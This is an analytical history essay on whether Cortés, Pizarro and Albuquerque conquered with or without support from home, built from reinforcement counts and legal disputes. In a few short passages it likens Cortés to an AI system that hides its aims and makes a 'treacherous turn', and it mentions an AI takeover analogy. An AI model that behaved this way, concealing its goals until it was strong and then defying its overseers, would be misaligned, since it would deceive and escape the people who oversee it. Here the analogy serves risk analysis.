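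In April 1521 Fonseca persuaded Adrian of Utrecht, the regent during Charles's absence, to commission Cristóbal de Tapia, a royal inspector in Hispaniola, to take over the government of Mexico and, if possible, arrest Cortés. Tapia landed in December, four months after Tenochtitlan fell, with a warrant from the royal government in Spain, which Narváez had lacked.

Cortés avoided meeting Tapia, so that Tapia could not present the warrant in person. He sent a Franciscan friar to welcome Tapia, and probably to bribe him. Representatives of the Spanish towns in Mexico, including one that Cortés had just founded for the purpose, met Tapia at Cempoala on 24 December. They used a traditional Castilian formula by which subjects accepted a royal order as binding but did not carry it out. Tapia went back to Hispaniola on the next ship.

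Cortés was willing to frustrate a royal official, but he handled Tapia much more carefully than he had Narváez, whom he had simply attacked. This was partly because Narváez had an army, and partly because openly resisting a royal warrant would have ruined Cortés's case that he had disobeyed a governor in order to serve the king.

Meanwhile, his agents in Spain, including his father, had kept pressing that case. As more treasure arrived from Mexico, Adrian took the dispute between Cortés and Velázquez away from Fonseca. Charles returned to Spain in July 1522, heard Cortés's representatives in August and appointed a new tribunal, which decided for Cortés. It allowed Velázquez to sue him for debt, but ruled that Velázquez's investment in the original fleet, even if larger than Cortés's, gave him no claim to credit for the conquest. On 15 October 1522 Charles named Cortés governor and captain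 general of New Spain, as Mexico was now called.

The news took eleven months to reach Cortés. By then Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, had landed north of Veracruz, arriving in July 1523 with 400 foot soldiers and 120 horsemen under a licence he had obtained through Fonseca. Cortés was gathering his captains for another fight between Spaniards when the decree came, together with an order forbidding Garay to interfere in New Spain. Cortés sent him copies, and Garay gave up without a battle when he saw them. The decree was probably not the only reason, because Cortés was far stronger by 1523 than when Narváez had landed.

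### A rebel, or the king's man?

The case for calling Cortés an unsupported rebel is strong. His governor tried to recall him before he left Cuba, then sent an army twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Officials in Seville impounded his gold. The regent's government tried to replace him. Charles gave him no title until more than a year after the war ended. If home backing means that authorities at home wanted an expedition to succeed and helped it, Cortés had very little after February 1519, apart from his friends and agents. He won anyway, which seems to support Kokotajlo's description of the conquests as the work of non-state entities.

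But nearly everything Cortés did in the dispute makes sense only if he expected the king to settle it. If he had meant to rule Mexico on his own account, he would have had little use for a town council and little reason to send the company's gold to Charles or keep agents at court for three years. His men also had reason to care about the result. If Charles had ruled for Velázquez, they would have been traitors with no secure title to any land or tribute Cortés gave them, and they could not have gone home safely to Cuba or Spain to spend their gold. Elliott concludes that Cortés knew victory in Mexico would be worth nothing without victory at court.

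Cortés's letters alone cannot settle the question, because a man who cared nothing for the king would also have called himself a loyal subject if he wanted a pardon. His conduct is better evidence. It shows that he thought he could not keep Mexico without royal approval, though not that he was loyal at heart.

Events after 1522 suggest that he was right. When Charles appointed Cortés governor, he also sent four royal officials to help him, and through them the Crown began to take control of the country. In 1524 one of Cortés's captains, Cristóbal de Olid, met Velázquez in Cuba, then occupied Honduras and disowned Cortés, much as Cortés had disowned Velázquez. Cortés threatened to have Velázquez arrested and sent to Spain, which alarmed the king's councillors. In 1526 a royal judge, Luis Ponce de León, arrived in Mexico City to investigate Cortés and suspended him as governor, even though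 Cortés's supporters had just regained control of the city. Two years later Cortés sailed to Spain to ask the king for redress. Charles made him a marquess with vast estates, but did not give him back the government of Mexico.

The evidence therefore favours the second view, although Cortés needed royal approval to keep Mexico. He captured Tenochtitlan without that approval, but with a reasonable hope of getting it later. It is hard to say how much this hope helped hold his army together. Elliott thought the men's loyalty would ultimately depend on whether Cortés could find and share out Moctezuma's riches. Some of his men plotted against him during the siege in 1521, so they evidently either doubted that the hope was worth much or preferred Velázquez. If Charles had taken Fonseca's advice in 1520 and declared Cortés a rebel, the news might well have split the army before the siege began.

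Premise 1 of the home-backing objection, that the conquistadors had home backing, is thus only partly true of Cortés's legitimacy. He had no valid commission for most of the war, and a critic of Kokotajlo should not write as though Spain had sent Cortés to conquer Mexico. But his company still depended on Spain. Its members called themselves a Spanish town, used Castilian law to choose their commander, and expected a Spanish king to reward them. They could do this only because Spain had a king whose decision other Spaniards would accept.

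### Cortés as an agent who departed from his orders

In his LessWrong essay on Cortés and competing conquerors, James Miller writes that Cortés acted against the orders of his patron, Velázquez, and that this reflects the potential for AI systems to develop "emergent interests" that diverge from their original programming. Miller gives the idea only a sentence, but details of the story fit it. Velázquez gave Cortés a narrow task and some discretion for emergencies, and Cortés used that discretion to do what the task excluded. Velázquez became suspicious early enough to issue a recall, but the people who were supposed to enforce it did not.

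The word "emergent" fits less well, because if Elliott is right about clause 27, Cortés already meant to found a settlement when he accepted the command and hid this until Velázquez could no longer stop him. That is closer to what writers on AI risk call a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong enough. Kokotajlo suggested in a comment on his essay that the conquests were precedents for treacherous turns, but he didn't say whether he was thinking of Velázquez or only of the Aztecs and Incas.

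Miller's comparison also leaves out the king. Cortés disobeyed the man who had sent him, but he sought approval from a higher authority, the king, shared the proceeds with him, and eventually lost his office to a judge the king sent. An AI system that had stopped following its developer's instructions might not need any higher authority's approval, and so might have no similar reason to give up what it had taken.

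## How much did men and supplies from outside decide the wars in Mexico and Peru?

Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards. At least half of them, and probably more than three-quarters, had reached Mexico after his first landing. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, a large minority of whom had joined him after he sailed from Panama. Premise 2 of the home-backing objection, that the conquistadors would have failed without home backing, depends partly on what these later arrivals made possible. Where they came from also matters, because most came from other Spanish colonies and few directly from Spain.

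Most of the figures come from participants, who often disagree. Cortés reported the size of his force in letters to Charles V, and he had reason to play down his losses. Bernal Díaz left fuller lists, but he wrote them from memory decades later.

### From the landing to the flight from Tenochtitlan

Bernal Díaz counted 508 soldiers at a muster on the way to Mexico, along with about 100 sailors and 16 horses. The sailors became soldiers when Cortés disabled his ships. Escambray's *Cortés y su partida a la conquista de México*, an article in a Cuban regional newspaper, gives a higher total of about 700 men and adds about 1,000 indigenous allies.

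Cortés drew heavily on Cuba to equip this force. He spent 12 days recruiting in the port of Trinidad, where, according to Escambray, he took some men against their will. He also stopped a passing ship, seized about 46 tonnes of bread and 1,500 sides of bacon, and paid the owner in gold. The owner then joined the expedition. So many residents left with the fleet that Trinidad was almost deserted.

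The first reinforcements came on a ship that reached Veracruz in July 1519 with news of Velázquez's licence. Bernal Díaz remembered ten soldiers and two horses on board, but in other accounts it carried about 60 men. The ship seems to have been one of Cortés's own, delayed in Cuba by repairs.

Narváez brought far more men in the spring of 1520, when he came to arrest Cortés. Cortés, in *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, put them at 800 foot soldiers and 80 horsemen, while Bernal Díaz put them at 1,400. Cortés sent gold to some of Narváez's officers before he attacked. He then returned the captured soldiers' weapons and promised them a share of Mexico's wealth, and most of them joined him. When he marched back to relieve his garrison in Tenochtitlan, most of the Spaniards under his command had come to Mexico with Narváez.

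Cortés lost a large part of this army within days. The Spaniards fled the city on the night of 30 June 1520, which they later called the Noche Triste, or Sad Night. Cortés told the king that he had lost 150 Spaniards and 45 horses. Bernal Díaz wrote that more than 860 men died in the flight and the fighting of the next few days, leaving about 440 men, some 20 horses, and no cannon or powder.

Cortés's later figures support Bernal Díaz. In late December Cortés reviewed 590 men in Tlaxcala, the independent city-state that had sheltered the survivors. Prescott counted about 150 men who had arrived by sea since the flight, so about 440 of the 590 were survivors. If Cortés had lost only 150 men in June, he should have had more than a thousand left.

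### The ships that came afterwards

Cortés first asked his garrison at Veracruz for help, and it sent seven men, all of them ill. According to Bernal Díaz, the soldiers turned the name of the group's leader, Lencero, into a joke about useless reinforcements. Cortés got better help from people who had not meant to help him.

Velázquez did not know that Narváez had lost, so he kept sending him ships with men and supplies. The first carried Pedro Barba, the lieutenant in Havana who had failed to stop Cortés in 1519. Cortés's harbour-master at Veracruz rowed out to greet Barba, told him that Narváez was in control of the country, and arrested him as soon as he came ashore. Barba became a captain of crossbowmen under Cortés. The crew of a second supply ship fell for much the same trick about a week later.

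Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, was meanwhile trying to start his own colony on the Pánuco river, farther up the coast. The local people defeated his settlers, and one group reached Veracruz so sick that Cortés's men nicknamed them "green bellies". Ships that Garay had sent to support the colony found nobody there and also went on to Veracruz. Their crews had few choices left, and one ship leaked so badly that its men had to run it ashore.

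Cortés also bought the whole cargo of a merchant ship that arrived from Spain and the Canary Islands with muskets, powder, crossbows and three horses. He sent officers to Hispaniola with gold to buy more. Early in 1521 three ships brought about 200 men, and Prescott thought they had most probably come from Hispaniola in response. A royal treasurer, Julián de Alderete, arrived from Spain about the same time.

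| Date | Arrival | Men | Horses | Sent by, and for whom | How Cortés got them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1519 | Landing force | about 500 soldiers and 100 sailors | 16 | Cortés, Velázquez and private lenders | his original company |
| July 1519 | One ship from Cuba | 10 to about 60 | 2 or more | Cortés's associates, for Cortés | they joined as planned |
| Spring 1520 | Narváez's army | 880 to 1,400 | about 80 | Velázquez, against Cortés | battle, gold and promises |
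| Autumn 1520 | Two supply ships from Cuba | 21 | 3 | Velázquez, for Narváez | deception |
| Autumn 1520 | Garay's companies from Jamaica | 150 or more | 17 or more | Garay, for Pánuco | their colony had failed |
| Autumn 1520 | Merchant ship from Spain and the Canaries | 13 | 3 | merchants, for sale | purchase |
| Early 1521 | Three ships, probably from Hispaniola | about 200 | uncertain | probably traders and officials, for Cortés | purchase and recruitment |

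The numbers for Garay's men are especially uncertain. Bernal Díaz listed groups of roughly 60, 50 and 40, but Cortés reported a single ship with about 120 men and fifteen horses. Even with Bernal Díaz's lower figures, more than four in five of the men who arrived after the first landing had set out to serve Velázquez, Narváez or Garay.

### How much of the siege force came later?

On 28 April 1521 Cortés reviewed his army at Texcoco. His third letter lists 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers, and a little over 700 other foot soldiers, a total of about 904. Bernal Díaz's figures come to 928. Kokotajlo's round figure of 1,000 is therefore slightly high.

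If 440 men survived the flight, the other 464 in the siege force, about 51 per cent, must have come later or from the garrison at Veracruz. Many of the survivors were also later arrivals, who had come with Narváez. Cortés's original followers made up perhaps a third of the army on the eve of the flight. If they died at the same rate as Narváez's men, only about 150 of them were left, and about 83 per cent of the siege force had arrived after the first landing.

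Bernal Díaz believed that Narváez's men died in greater numbers because they tried to carry away more gold. If the original followers were twice as likely to survive, about 220 of them would have been left, and the later arrivals' share would fall to 76 per cent. A reasonable estimate of that share is therefore three-quarters to five-sixths, though nobody drew up a list that could confirm it.

Accounts that give the company's size at only one moment leave out this turnover. *The Conquest of the Mainland*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, quotes the historian Inga Clendinnen's description of the Spaniards as "never numbering much more than four hundred or so". That figure fits the force that first entered Tenochtitlan and the survivors of the flight, but it is less than half the force that besieged the city. A reader could easily assume that the same 400 men fought throughout.

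### Horses, powder and iron

Later ships supplied an even larger share of the horses. Cortés landed with 16 and had 86 at Texcoco, so at least four-fifths of those had come after the landing. By Bernal Díaz's figures, about 20 horses survived the flight and 23 arrived by sea in the autumn, which roughly matches the 40 Cortés had in December. Prescott wrote that the three ships of early 1521 brought 70 or 80 more, but the total had risen by only 46 by the end of April, so his figure is too high unless a good many horses died within weeks.

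Kokotajlo wrote that Cortés's troops were "cut off from resupply", while the Aztecs could draw on their own country. The troops were cut off for some weeks after the flight from Tenochtitlan and during long stretches of the march inland, but not for the war as a whole. In December 1520 Cortés complained that he had very little gunpowder. By April he had ten hundredweight, roughly 460 kilograms, and 18 cannon. During the siege he ran short again. A ship from Juan Ponce de León's failed expedition to Florida reached Veracruz, and the garrison sent the ship's powder and crossbows on to Cortés.

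The Spaniards could replace some goods locally. Cortés asked towns near Texcoco to make copper arrowheads for his crossbows, and Bernal Díaz recalled that they delivered more than 50,000 within about a week. Local people could copy a crossbow bolt from a sample, but they had no iron and no horses to breed.

Cortés used both local and imported materials to build the 13 brigantines, small sailing vessels with oars, that he used to control the lake around the city. Carpenters from Tlaxcala cut the timber under a Spanish shipwright, and thousands of porters carried it over the mountains. According to Cortés, 8,000 people worked for fifty days on a canal to launch the boats. The anchors, nails and rigging came from the ships he had disabled in 1519. 14ymedio's *Hernán Cortés, el primer balsero de Cuba*, an opinion column, points out that wood was plentiful in Mexico but nobody there could make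 the metal parts. So the expedition still depended on its Spanish iron two years after the landing, although Cortés had brought much of it with him.

### What could Cortés have done without them?

About 400 Spaniards and their local allies marched to Tenochtitlan and captured Moctezuma, the emperor of the largest state in Mexico, with almost no reinforcement. Only one ship had joined them by then, in July 1519, and their chances would have been nearly the same without it. Their success is the strongest evidence in Kokotajlo's favour.

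The Spaniards might not have held Moctezuma for long. According to Bernal Díaz, before Narváez arrived Moctezuma had warned Cortés to leave because his people meant to kill the Spaniards. Cortés asked for time to build ships. Even then, when he depended least on outside help, he was probably stalling in the hope that his envoys would send men from Spain.

It is harder to judge how Cortés would have done without Narváez, who did him so much harm before his men became useful. If Narváez had never come, Cortés would have stayed in the capital in May 1520. His deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, might then not have carried out the festival massacre of Aztec nobles that set off the uprising. Narváez's company also probably brought smallpox to the mainland. The epidemic struck Tenochtitlan between September and December 1520, according to the University of Warwick, and it killed many of Cortés's allies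 too. Without Narváez, Cortés might have avoided the disaster of June, but he would have had fewer Spaniards to face any later revolt, and the city's people would have been healthier.

If Narváez had instead come and lost, but his men had refused to join Cortés, Cortés would have returned to a city already in revolt with only a few hundred Spaniards. He actually had more than 1,300, and even they barely got out alive. His chances without the reinforcements look very poor in that case.

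After the flight, the company survived mainly because Tlaxcala took it in. The Tlaxcalans could have killed the 440 wounded and exhausted men, and some of their leaders wanted to. In August Cortés led these survivors and a large Tlaxcalan army against Tepeaca, a province allied to the Aztecs. He won before most of the autumn ships arrived, so the recovery did not depend on those ships.

The siege of Tenochtitlan depended on men from outside. *Cortes Begins to Retake Tenochtitlan with Brigantines* (Fitch, 2004) prints a passage from Cortés's third letter in which he kept 300 men for the 13 boats and sent the rest to camps at the ends of the causeways that joined the island to the shore, with about 200 Spaniards in each. With only the 590 men he had in December, he would have had fewer than 300 left for the camps after crewing the boats. He could have filled one camp and perhaps a weak second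 one, so food and fighters could have kept entering the city by the other roads.

With only the 440 survivors, Cortés would have had about 140 men for the land camps, no cannon except the few left at Veracruz, and hardly any powder. He might have waited a year and tried again, or raided the lake towns until more allies joined him. But he could not have mounted the siege of May 1521, and delay would have given the Aztecs time to recover from smallpox and copy more Spanish tactics. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for the fall of Tenochtitlan but weak for the seizure of Moctezuma in 1519.

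### Could more allies have replaced the reinforcements?

Indigenous allies far outnumbered the Spaniards, so 300 Spaniards more or fewer may seem trivial. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasised the allies' numbers when he introduced his interview with the military historian Si Sheppard on 1 October 2026. He said that in the conquests of both Mexico and Peru, 99 per cent of the conquistadors' forces were the people they were trying to subjugate (Patel, 2026, *Si Sheppard*). He also compared the conquests to an AI takeover, in which an alien force would use better technology and "diplomatic cunning" against a much larger society.

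Patel's percentage fits the siege of Tenochtitlan. If 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 allies, the range Kokotajlo gives, the allies made up 98.8 to 99.5 per cent of the army. The percentage does not fit Cajamarca, where Pizarro's 168 men attacked Atahualpa's retinue with few or no native soldiers. Patel's introduction does not mention later ships. Sheppard touches on what made them possible when he begins his answer by describing how generations of captains reported on winds, tides and currents until the Atlantic became "a superhighway". Reinforcements could reach Cortés because this knowledge was common among Spanish pilots by his time.

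The Spaniards' allies did much of what reinforcements would otherwise have had to do. They supplied food and porters, filled in the canals that Aztec defenders had cut across the causeways, and did most of the fighting in the streets. The Tlaxcalans also knew the country and had fought the Aztecs for generations, so they could do things that no Spanish reinforcements could have done. But they had not taken Tenochtitlan in all that time, because the city was protected by its lake and attackers in canoes could not easily beat defenders who also had canoes.

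The Spaniards' particular skills and equipment made the difference. A horseman could break up infantry in open ground, and brigantines could sink canoes and protect both flanks of men on a causeway. The boats needed crews who knew ships, and Bernal Díaz recalled that Cortés had to force former sailors to row because they thought it beneath them. Another thousand Tlaxcalans could not have replaced these men without months of training.

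*Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan* (Fitch, 2004) prints Cortés's description of how the parts of his army worked together. Cortés had 200 Spanish infantry in his causeway camp, only 25 of them archers or musketeers, and more than 250 men on the brigantines. He planned to push deep into the city with the boats supporting him on both sides. Under this plan, the men at the front depended on the boat crews, and both depended on the allied warriors who held and levelled the ground they took.

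Some allies also changed sides once Cortés looked likely to win. During the siege, the lakeside city of Xochimilco and a number of Otomí villages, which had been Aztec subjects, offered him their service and apologised for the delay (Fitch, 2004, *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies*). Cortés did not fully trust them. According to the same letter, he told them to be ready for an attack in two days so that he could find out whether they were true allies (Fitch, 2004, *Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan*).

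At the end of June 1521 the Aztecs routed one of Cortés's assaults and captured dozens of Spaniards, whom they sacrificed in view of the camps. Aztec priests promised that the rest would be dead within about ten days, and most of the allies went home. The Spaniards kept their camps with the help of the boats, and the allies began to return after the ten days had passed. A smaller company might not have lasted until then. A headcount of the Spanish reinforcements therefore understates their importance, because they also brought in allies, who were drawn to a force that looked able to win and could be won back if it survived a defeat.

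### Pizarro's force in Peru

Pizarro left Panama at the start of 1531 with about 180 men, and ships kept adding to them for the next six years.

| Date | Force | Spaniards | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1531 | Pizarro's company | about 180 | Panama, with recruits from Spain |
| 1531 | Sebastián de Benalcázar's company | about 30 | Nicaragua |
| 1531 to 1532 | Hernando de Soto's company | about 100 | Nicaragua |
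| November 1532 | At Cajamarca | 168, including 62 horsemen | those above, less deaths and garrisons |
| Early 1533 | Almagro's company | 150 to 200 | Panama and Nicaragua |
| 1534 | Pedro de Alvarado's former followers | most of about 500 | Guatemala |
| May 1536 | In Cuzco when Manco Inca besieged it | about 200 | men already in Peru |
| 1536 | Columns sent from Lima to relieve Cuzco | about 200 to 400 | men already in Peru |
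| 1536 to 1537 | Help from other colonies | several hundred | Hispaniola, Panama, Mexico and elsewhere |

Benalcázar and Soto sailed from Nicaragua with their own followers. Soto had his own ships and horses and expected a high command in return. Together they brought about 130 (42 per cent) of the 310 men who had joined Pizarro by the summer of 1532. Some of the 310 died of disease or in fighting on the coast, and Pizarro left more than 50 at San Miguel, the first Spanish town in Peru. He marched inland with 177. Nine turned back when he offered them the chance, and the other 168 went on to Cajamarca.

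If neither Benalcázar nor Soto had come, and Pizarro had suffered similar losses and left a similar share of his men on the coast, he would have reached Cajamarca with fewer than a hundred. It is hard to say whether that would have been enough. The ambush worked because Atahualpa walked into an enclosed square with a mostly unarmed retinue, and no Spaniard died. Atahualpa might have been just as confident facing 97 men as he was facing 168. But with so few men, Pizarro might not have marched into the mountains at all, since an Inca army of tens of thousands was camped outside the town.

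After capturing Atahualpa, Pizarro stayed in Cajamarca for about nine months while gold came in for the ransom. He set out for Cuzco only after Almagro's reinforcements had roughly doubled the strength he had on the day of the ambush. On the way, in November 1533, Inca troops caught Soto and the advance guard of horsemen on a steep slope at Vilcaconga, killed several Spaniards and fought until dark. Almagro came up during the night with fresh horsemen, and Soto's men heard his trumpets and knew that help had arrived. Without Almagro, the Incas might well have destroyed the best part of Pizarro's cavalry the next morning.

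Pizarro had local help on this march too. Supporters of Huáscar, the brother Atahualpa had defeated, saw the Spaniards as useful against Atahualpa's generals. The Huanca, a people of the central highlands, supplied food, porters and warriors, and later submitted knotted-cord records of these contributions as evidence in a Spanish court. Such allies might eventually have got a smaller Spanish force to Cuzco, but they could not have supplied the extra horses that saved Soto.

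### The siege of Cuzco and the lost relief columns

In May 1536 Manco Inca surrounded Cuzco with an army that contemporaries put at 100,000 or more. About 200 Spaniards were inside, fewer than half of them on horseback. Francisco Pizarro was in Lima, his new capital on the coast, and sent one column after another into the mountains to relieve them, but none reached Cuzco. Prescott put the columns at 400 men in all, while later estimates of the dead are nearer 200.

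The garrison nevertheless held the city for most of a year. Cañari and Chachapoya warriors, whose peoples had suffered under Inca rule, fought beside it, and some Inca nobles in the city stayed on the Spanish side. In the first weeks the defenders recaptured Sacsayhuamán, the fortress above the city, from which Manco's men had been attacking them. Many of the besiegers later went home to plant their fields. The reinforcements from Lima never reached the garrison, so they did not help it hold out during these months.

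Lima's defenders also beat off an Inca attack before most of the overseas help arrived. The native ruler of Huaylas, whose daughter had borne Francisco Pizarro two children, sent him an army. Pizarro's horsemen killed the Inca commander on the flat ground outside the city.

Pizarro had written to the governors of other colonies asking for men. The royal court in Hispaniola sent 400 under Diego de Fuenmayor. Cortés, who by then had estates and ships on the Pacific coast of Mexico, sent weapons and supplies, so Mexico was now supporting the war in Peru only seventeen years after Spaniards had invaded it. Much of this aid came too late to decide the siege, but it allowed Pizarro to send several hundred men inland at the end of 1536 without stripping Lima of its defenders.

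Manco finally withdrew from Cuzco in the spring of 1537, as Almagro approached with several hundred Spaniards on his way back from a failed expedition to Chile. Many of these men had come to Peru with Pedro de Alvarado. Almagro, who had not come to rescue the Pizarros, promptly took the city from them and imprisoned two of the brothers.

So the garrison saved itself in 1536, but most of its members had come to Peru after the first 180. Pizarro's original company could not have held Cuzco, Lima and the coastal towns at once, or carried on after losing hundreds of men in the mountains. The Spanish population kept growing after the siege, to more than 5,000 by Manco's death in 1544 and about 10,000 by 1560. By then the Incas would have had to defeat a colony many times larger than the company that captured Atahualpa.

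### Did the conquerors pay for their own reinforcements?

Kokotajlo replied that successful colonisation had produced the armadas sent to India. The same reply applies to some of the men and supplies that arrived in Mexico and Peru. If a conqueror buys reinforcements with plunder, they are partly his own achievement and not simply help from home.

The conquistadors attracted or paid for some of their own reinforcements and supplies, most clearly in Peru. In 1531 Pizarro's men robbed Coaque, a town on the coast of present-day Ecuador, and found gold and emeralds. Pizarro sent about 20,000 pesos' worth of gold back to Panama and Nicaragua to show what the country held, and Benalcázar and Soto arrived in the following months. Inca treasure paid for Almagro's purchase of Alvarado's ships and men in 1534. In Mexico, Cortés paid for the merchant ship and its cargo, and probably for much of what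 the three ships of 1521 carried.

But Narváez brought by far the largest reinforcement of the Mexican war, in about 18 ships, and Velázquez had paid for it. Cortés's gold helped win over the men only after they arrived.

Plunder could also buy reinforcements only from people who had them to sell. Pizarro could not have exchanged his gold for horses anywhere in the Inca empire. He needed Spanish settlements within a few weeks' sail, where breeders had raised horses for a generation and young men would risk their lives for a share of treasure. Victories made the settlers much more willing to help, but could not have created the settlements. Kokotajlo is right that Spanish strength grew partly because of the conquests, but his critics can still count that growth as home backing, since it depended on other Spaniards at every step.

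### Support from Spain, or from the colonies?

Kokotajlo is nearly right that the conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", if home means Spain. The Crown sent Cortés no army before Tenochtitlan fell, and the merchant ship from Spain and the Canaries brought thirteen men. Even if all three ships of early 1521 had also sailed from Spain, only about one in six of the men who arrived after the landing would have come directly from there. Kokotajlo's concession that Spain "did send reinforcements" therefore slightly overstates Spain's part in the Mexican war.

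The statement is wrong about the Caribbean colonies. Cuba supplied the first expedition and then, unintentionally, most of its replacements. Jamaica supplied at least 150 men and some of the best horses, and Hispaniola probably sent the ships that brought the army to full strength for the siege. Panama and Nicaragua did the same for Pizarro. The conquistadors lived in these colonies. Most of Cortés's followers had spent years in the islands and had creditors, relatives and farms there. A ship from Cuba took a couple of weeks to reach Veracruz, while a request to the king could go unanswered for a year or more.

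Kokotajlo could reply that an army sent to arrest Cortés hardly counts as support for him, and that he deserves the credit for capturing it. That is a fair judgement of his skill, but he still depended on the society that kept producing such armies. Velázquez and Garay were competing with him for the same country, and each lost men and horses to him because their soldiers spoke his language, wanted what he was offering and could change captains without changing their king. Even if he had defeated an army without these ties to him, he could not have recruited its soldiers.

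## How far did Afonso de Albuquerque depend on Lisbon?

Albuquerque depended on Lisbon for his command, his ships and nearly all his European soldiers. King Manuel of Portugal appointed him, paid his men and sent a fleet to India almost every year, whereas the Spanish Crown usually licensed private captains to conquer at their own cost. But letters between Portugal and India took so long that Albuquerque often had to act without knowing what the king wanted, and he sometimes disobeyed the orders he did have.

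Much of the evidence comes from Albuquerque and his family. He wrote long, blunt letters to the king, and his son Brás later compiled *The Commentaries of the Great Afonso Dalboquerque, Second Viceroy of India*, a history that praises him throughout. Prestage's *Afonso de Albuquerque* (1929) compares both with other Portuguese chronicles and with his enemies' letters. Prestage admired Albuquerque and had the racial prejudices of his time (he partly attributed Portuguese victories to white "moral superiority"), but he usually makes clear which chronicler each claim comes from. The chroniclers had reason to exaggerate the size of enemy armies.

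### The yearly fleets

When Albuquerque became governor in India in 1509, another royal commander had already won control of the sea. Vasco da Gama had first reached India by sea in 1498 with three ships and fewer than 160 men. He lost about half his ships and men on the voyage, but his cargo was valuable enough for the king to send more fleets. The king made spices a royal monopoly, though private merchants could send ships with the fleets by agreement with him. In 1505 the king sent Francisco de Almeida with 20 ships and 1,500 soldiers to stay in India as viceroy. Almeida based himself at Cochin, a south-western port whose ruler was already a Portuguese ally. In February 1509 he defeated a combined Egyptian and Indian fleet off Diu, farther north.

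The fleets' timetable depended on the winds. They left Lisbon between February and April, rounded Africa and usually reached India in September or October. They loaded pepper, left around the turn of the year and got home in the summer. A letter Albuquerque wrote in autumn 1510 would reach Lisbon in mid-1511, after that year's outward fleet had sailed. The king's answer had to wait for the fleet of spring 1512, which reached India that autumn. In October 1510 Albuquerque asked for Swiss officers to train his infantry, and he got them two years later.

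Portugal also had trouble finding enough men. It had only about a million and a half people and was also fighting in Morocco. Disease and shipwreck killed many of those who sailed. In 1506 the king had to release convicts to complete the crews of one fleet. In November 1510 Albuquerque counted only 2,000 Portuguese in all of India, and wrote that 400 men lacked swords, lances and armour. In 1512 he asked for 3,000 well-armed men. He estimated their pay at 120,000 cruzados, a Portuguese gold coin, or about an eighth of the million that the king drew from the East, and argued that this yearly income justified the expense.

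His best-known conquests all relied on ships that had come from Portugal, though the king had often sent them for some other purpose.

| Attack | Ships | Portuguese | Where the ships came from | What the king had ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | 6 | fewer than 500 | the fleet of 1506 | raid shipping near the Red Sea and gather information about Hormuz |
| Goa, February 1510 | 23 | about 1,600 | earlier fleets, including that of 1509 | uncertain |
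| Goa, November 1510 | 23 | 1,680 to 2,000 | earlier fleets and part of the fleet of 1510 | other tasks for the new ships |
| Malacca, 1511 | 18 | 800 | ships already in India | conquest by a different commander |

### Hormuz, 1507 to 1508

Albuquerque left Lisbon in April 1506 with six ships. He had orders to intercept Muslim merchant ships at the mouth of the Red Sea, and a secret royal document that made him successor to the viceroy, Almeida, when Almeida's three-year term ended. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque helped the king plan the seizure of the Indian Ocean ports that year. Prestage thought Albuquerque had probably proposed something of the kind, but noted that the writers who state it as fact cite no authority.

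When food ran short, Albuquerque sailed for Hormuz, a rich island city that controlled trade through the Persian Gulf. The chronicler Gaspar Correa wrote that the king had ordered its conquest. Prestage rejects this, because such orders would have been revealed when Albuquerque's captains accused him of exceeding his instructions. Albuquerque found 60 ships and 100 armed boats waiting. He defeated them in six hours with gunfire and boarding parties, and Hormuz agreed to pay tribute and gave him a site for a fort.

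Albuquerque won this battle without reinforcements and apparently on his own initiative. Of all his victories, it best fits Kokotajlo's picture of a small force acting alone. But he could not hold what he had won. His captains, led by João da Nova, wanted to capture merchant ships and load spices in India. They protested in writing that the king had not ordered a fort and that they could not spare men to garrison it. Albuquerque tore up their first protest and had the second built into the fort's gateway. According to a chronicle translated in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, he told them they could resign and give up their ships, which he would take "because they belong to the King".

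Khwaja Atar, the minister who ruled Hormuz, learned of the quarrel and sheltered four Portuguese deserters. Albuquerque blockaded the city in January 1508 to get them back. *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* relates that three captains then slipped away with their ships to complain about him to the viceroy, Almeida. Da Nova followed, and Albuquerque told Almeida that he would have taken the city within fifteen days if they had not left. He tried again to take it that September, after two more ships from Portugal had joined him. Khwaja Atar gave him a copy of a letter in which Almeida condemned his conduct, and he gave up after two months.

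Albuquerque got his command in India only because a letter from the king arrived, whereas Cortés had claimed his authority from a town council of his own men. Albuquerque reached India in December 1508 and asked Almeida to hand over the government. Almeida refused, and later sent him as a prisoner to Cananor, another port on the same coast. The dispute ended only in October 1509, when Fernando Coutinho, the Marshal of Portugal, arrived with a fleet and royal orders to install Albuquerque. Almeida kissed the king's letter, placed it on his head in respect and prepared to leave.

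### Goa, 1510

Coutinho died in January 1510 during a failed attack on the port of Calicut, and Albuquerque took over his ships. In February he sailed north, announcing that he was bound for Hormuz and the Red Sea. Al-Qasimi's documentary history of the region lists the advice that two of Albuquerque's captains gave him on 13 February about destroying Turkish ships there. But Timoja, a Hindu pirate captain, urged him to attack Goa instead, and the city surrendered on 17 February. It is unclear whether the king had wanted this. Albuquerque later wrote that Coutinho had brought orders to take Goa, but that letter seems to survive only in his son's book.

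Goa belonged to the kingdom of Bijapur. In May its ruler returned with an army that the Portuguese put at 40,000. The inhabitants rose against the Portuguese, and the local auxiliaries deserted. Albuquerque's captains made him withdraw to the ships, but the monsoon kept them from reaching the open sea. The fleet lay under enemy guns for about three months, and the men resorted to eating rats and the leather covers of trunks. On 4 August Albuquerque got away with 300 sick men.

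By mid-September fourteen ships had arrived from Portugal with about 1,500 men, according to the *Commentaries*. The king could not have sent any of them to recapture Goa, because they had left before he could have known that Albuquerque had taken it. Gonçalo de Sequeira commanded seven of the ships. João Serrão commanded three, with orders to explore the entrance to the Red Sea. Diogo Mendes de Vasconcelos commanded the other four, and the king had told him to conquer Malacca, a port on the Malay Peninsula, and govern it independently of Albuquerque.

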